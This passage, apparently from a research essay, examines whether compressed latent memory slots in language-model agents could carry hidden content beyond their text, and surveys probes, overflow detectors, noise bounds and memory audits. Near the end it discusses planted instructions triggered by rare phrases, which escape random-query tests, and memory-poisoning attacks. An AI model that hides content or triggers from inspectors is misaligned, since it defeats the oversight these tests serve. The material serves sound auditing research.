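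In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods in which one language model uses another's internal vectors to answer questions about the input, such as what currency is used in the country it mentions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best method averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question, and the same model also scored 0.64 when given only the input text. With Ministral, the text alone did better, by 0.68 to 0.61. They then trained a model to reconstruct the input from the vectors and answered from the reconstruction, which came close to the best method on most kinds of question. Correct answers from a vector are therefore weak evidence that the vector holds anything beyond the text.

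*HyLaT* (2026) needs such a baseline. Its agents exchange latent vectors as well as text, and in a two-dimensional plot the vectors from five datasets form separate clusters. The paper concludes that the vectors organise information by meaning rather than by surface form. But the datasets differ in vocabulary, so simple word counts might produce the same clusters.

Researchers have also used probes on memory slots to look for missing content. Colaco and Lahjouji warn that an opaque vector can silently drop what a later question needs. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues call this *overflow* in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). By their definition, a passage and a question together show overflow when the model answers correctly from the full text but wrongly from the compressed token. They tried to predict overflow for xRAG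 on three question sets. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of overflow above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length, predictability and compressibility of the text | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Statistics of the compressed vector, such as how evenly its values are spread | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| The passage's vectors, before and after conversion for the reader | 0.65 to 0.69 |
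| The same vectors and those for the question | 0.70 to 0.73 |

The vectors help, but the text-only baseline is weak because it uses only three summary figures. The main results include no detector that reads the whole passage and none that uses only the question, so part of the final gain may come from recognising hard questions. A detector like this addresses the completeness claim, but a slot could pass it and still contain something reconstruction does not show, such as the news about the dentist.

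Probes also detect only the properties that somebody thinks to look for. Finding a property in the slots doesn't show that the reader uses it, so a positive result should be followed by a test of the reader's answers.

### Leaving the slot no spare room

If exact copying needs nearly all of a slot's capacity, little room remains for anything else. An inspector could test this by rounding the slot's numbers more and more coarsely, or adding noise, and checking whether the reader's other answers change while the copy is still exact. If they do, either the lost precision carried something that copying did not need, or the damage itself interferes with the reader. The inspector can test for interference by rounding slots for other texts in the same way.

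If adding noise to the slot leaves the answers unchanged until the copy fails, that is little evidence that the slot holds only the text, because extra content can withstand more noise than the text can. For example, a tendency to answer briefly may shift thousands of the slot's numbers slightly in the same direction, and it would survive noise that makes a telephone number unrecoverable.

It is also doubtful that anyone could shrink present slots far enough. Rounding to one bit per number would still leave the in-context autoencoder's slots far too much room, and noise would have to be overwhelming. By Shannon's formula, a number with signal power S and random noise of power N can carry at most

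½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

The 128 slots contain 524,288 numbers, and a 512-token passage needs at most about 7,700 bits, or 0.015 bits per number. To limit the slots to carrying that much information, the noise would need about 50 times their power. As far as the published methods here show, no existing compressor has been trained to write slots for use with this much noise. An ordinary reader would almost certainly fail to copy the passage from them.

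Tarasov and colleagues' measurements suggest that crude ways of shrinking the vectors fail early. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 directions accounted for 99% of the variation among the vectors along a search, but near-perfect copying required substantially more, so an inspector can't assume that directions with little variation are unused. They also tried restricting vectors for SmolLM2-1.7B to 256 coordinates, with one shared map from the coordinates to the full vector. When they trained the map together with the coordinates for 50 texts, the vectors stored 742 tokens on average. When they froze the map and applied it to 50 new texts, the average fell to 9. Only the frozen map limits a new slot to 256 numbers, and with it the copies were nearly useless.

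Cheng and colleagues obtained a similar result by sending fewer layers of a cache. With a method that passed on 11 of 36 layers, 32% of answers on the private-list test were correct, compared with 24% for a list that lacked the information needed to answer the question. Sending fewer layers removed most of the extra content, but not all of it.

### What an inspector of an agent's memory could believe

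These tests matter most for *latent memory*, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines as memory that a model carries in its internal representations rather than in readable text. According to this survey, an agent may get latent memory by using an auxiliary model to generate vectors, reusing earlier caches, or compressing its own internal states. A cache from the middle of a conversation depends on everything before it, so reading back one passage shows little about what else the cache contains.

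Published audits of agent memory already plant information and check what happens to it. *MemAudit* (2026) simulates users with 31 hidden characteristics, lets them reveal some of these while an agent helps them with tasks, and measures how many it can recover from the agent's stored memory. Because the researchers know the true answers, they can trace a failure to what the user revealed, what the agent stored or how the audit read it. An unrelated 2026 paper with the same short title starts from harmful behaviour and estimates which stored entries caused it. Removing the suspected entries greatly reduced the success of attacks. Removal is harder with a set of slots, which has no separate entry to delete.

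If a latent memory passes all six tests, the inspector could reasonably believe that, with this compressor and this reader, nothing beyond the text has a large or frequent effect on the kinds of query tested. If 3,000 randomly chosen queries produce no deviation, fewer than one in 1,000 queries of that kind would produce one, with 95% confidence. That bound gives little protection against an instruction that takes effect only after a particular phrase, because whoever planted it could choose a phrase that random queries almost never contain. The tests also don't cover a later reader that can use content the present one ignores.

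Conclusions the model works out in advance are especially easy to miss. Re-encoding cannot reveal them, and they stay in the slot when the other inputs change. Substitution or a probe would find the diabetes diagnosis only if the inspector asked about health.

Records of how the slots were produced would add more assurance than further testing. If they show that the compressor received only the passage, and its weights can be inspected, the data-processing argument rules out outside facts except those in the weights. The inspector could then focus on what the compressor infers from the passage and how its slots steer the reader.
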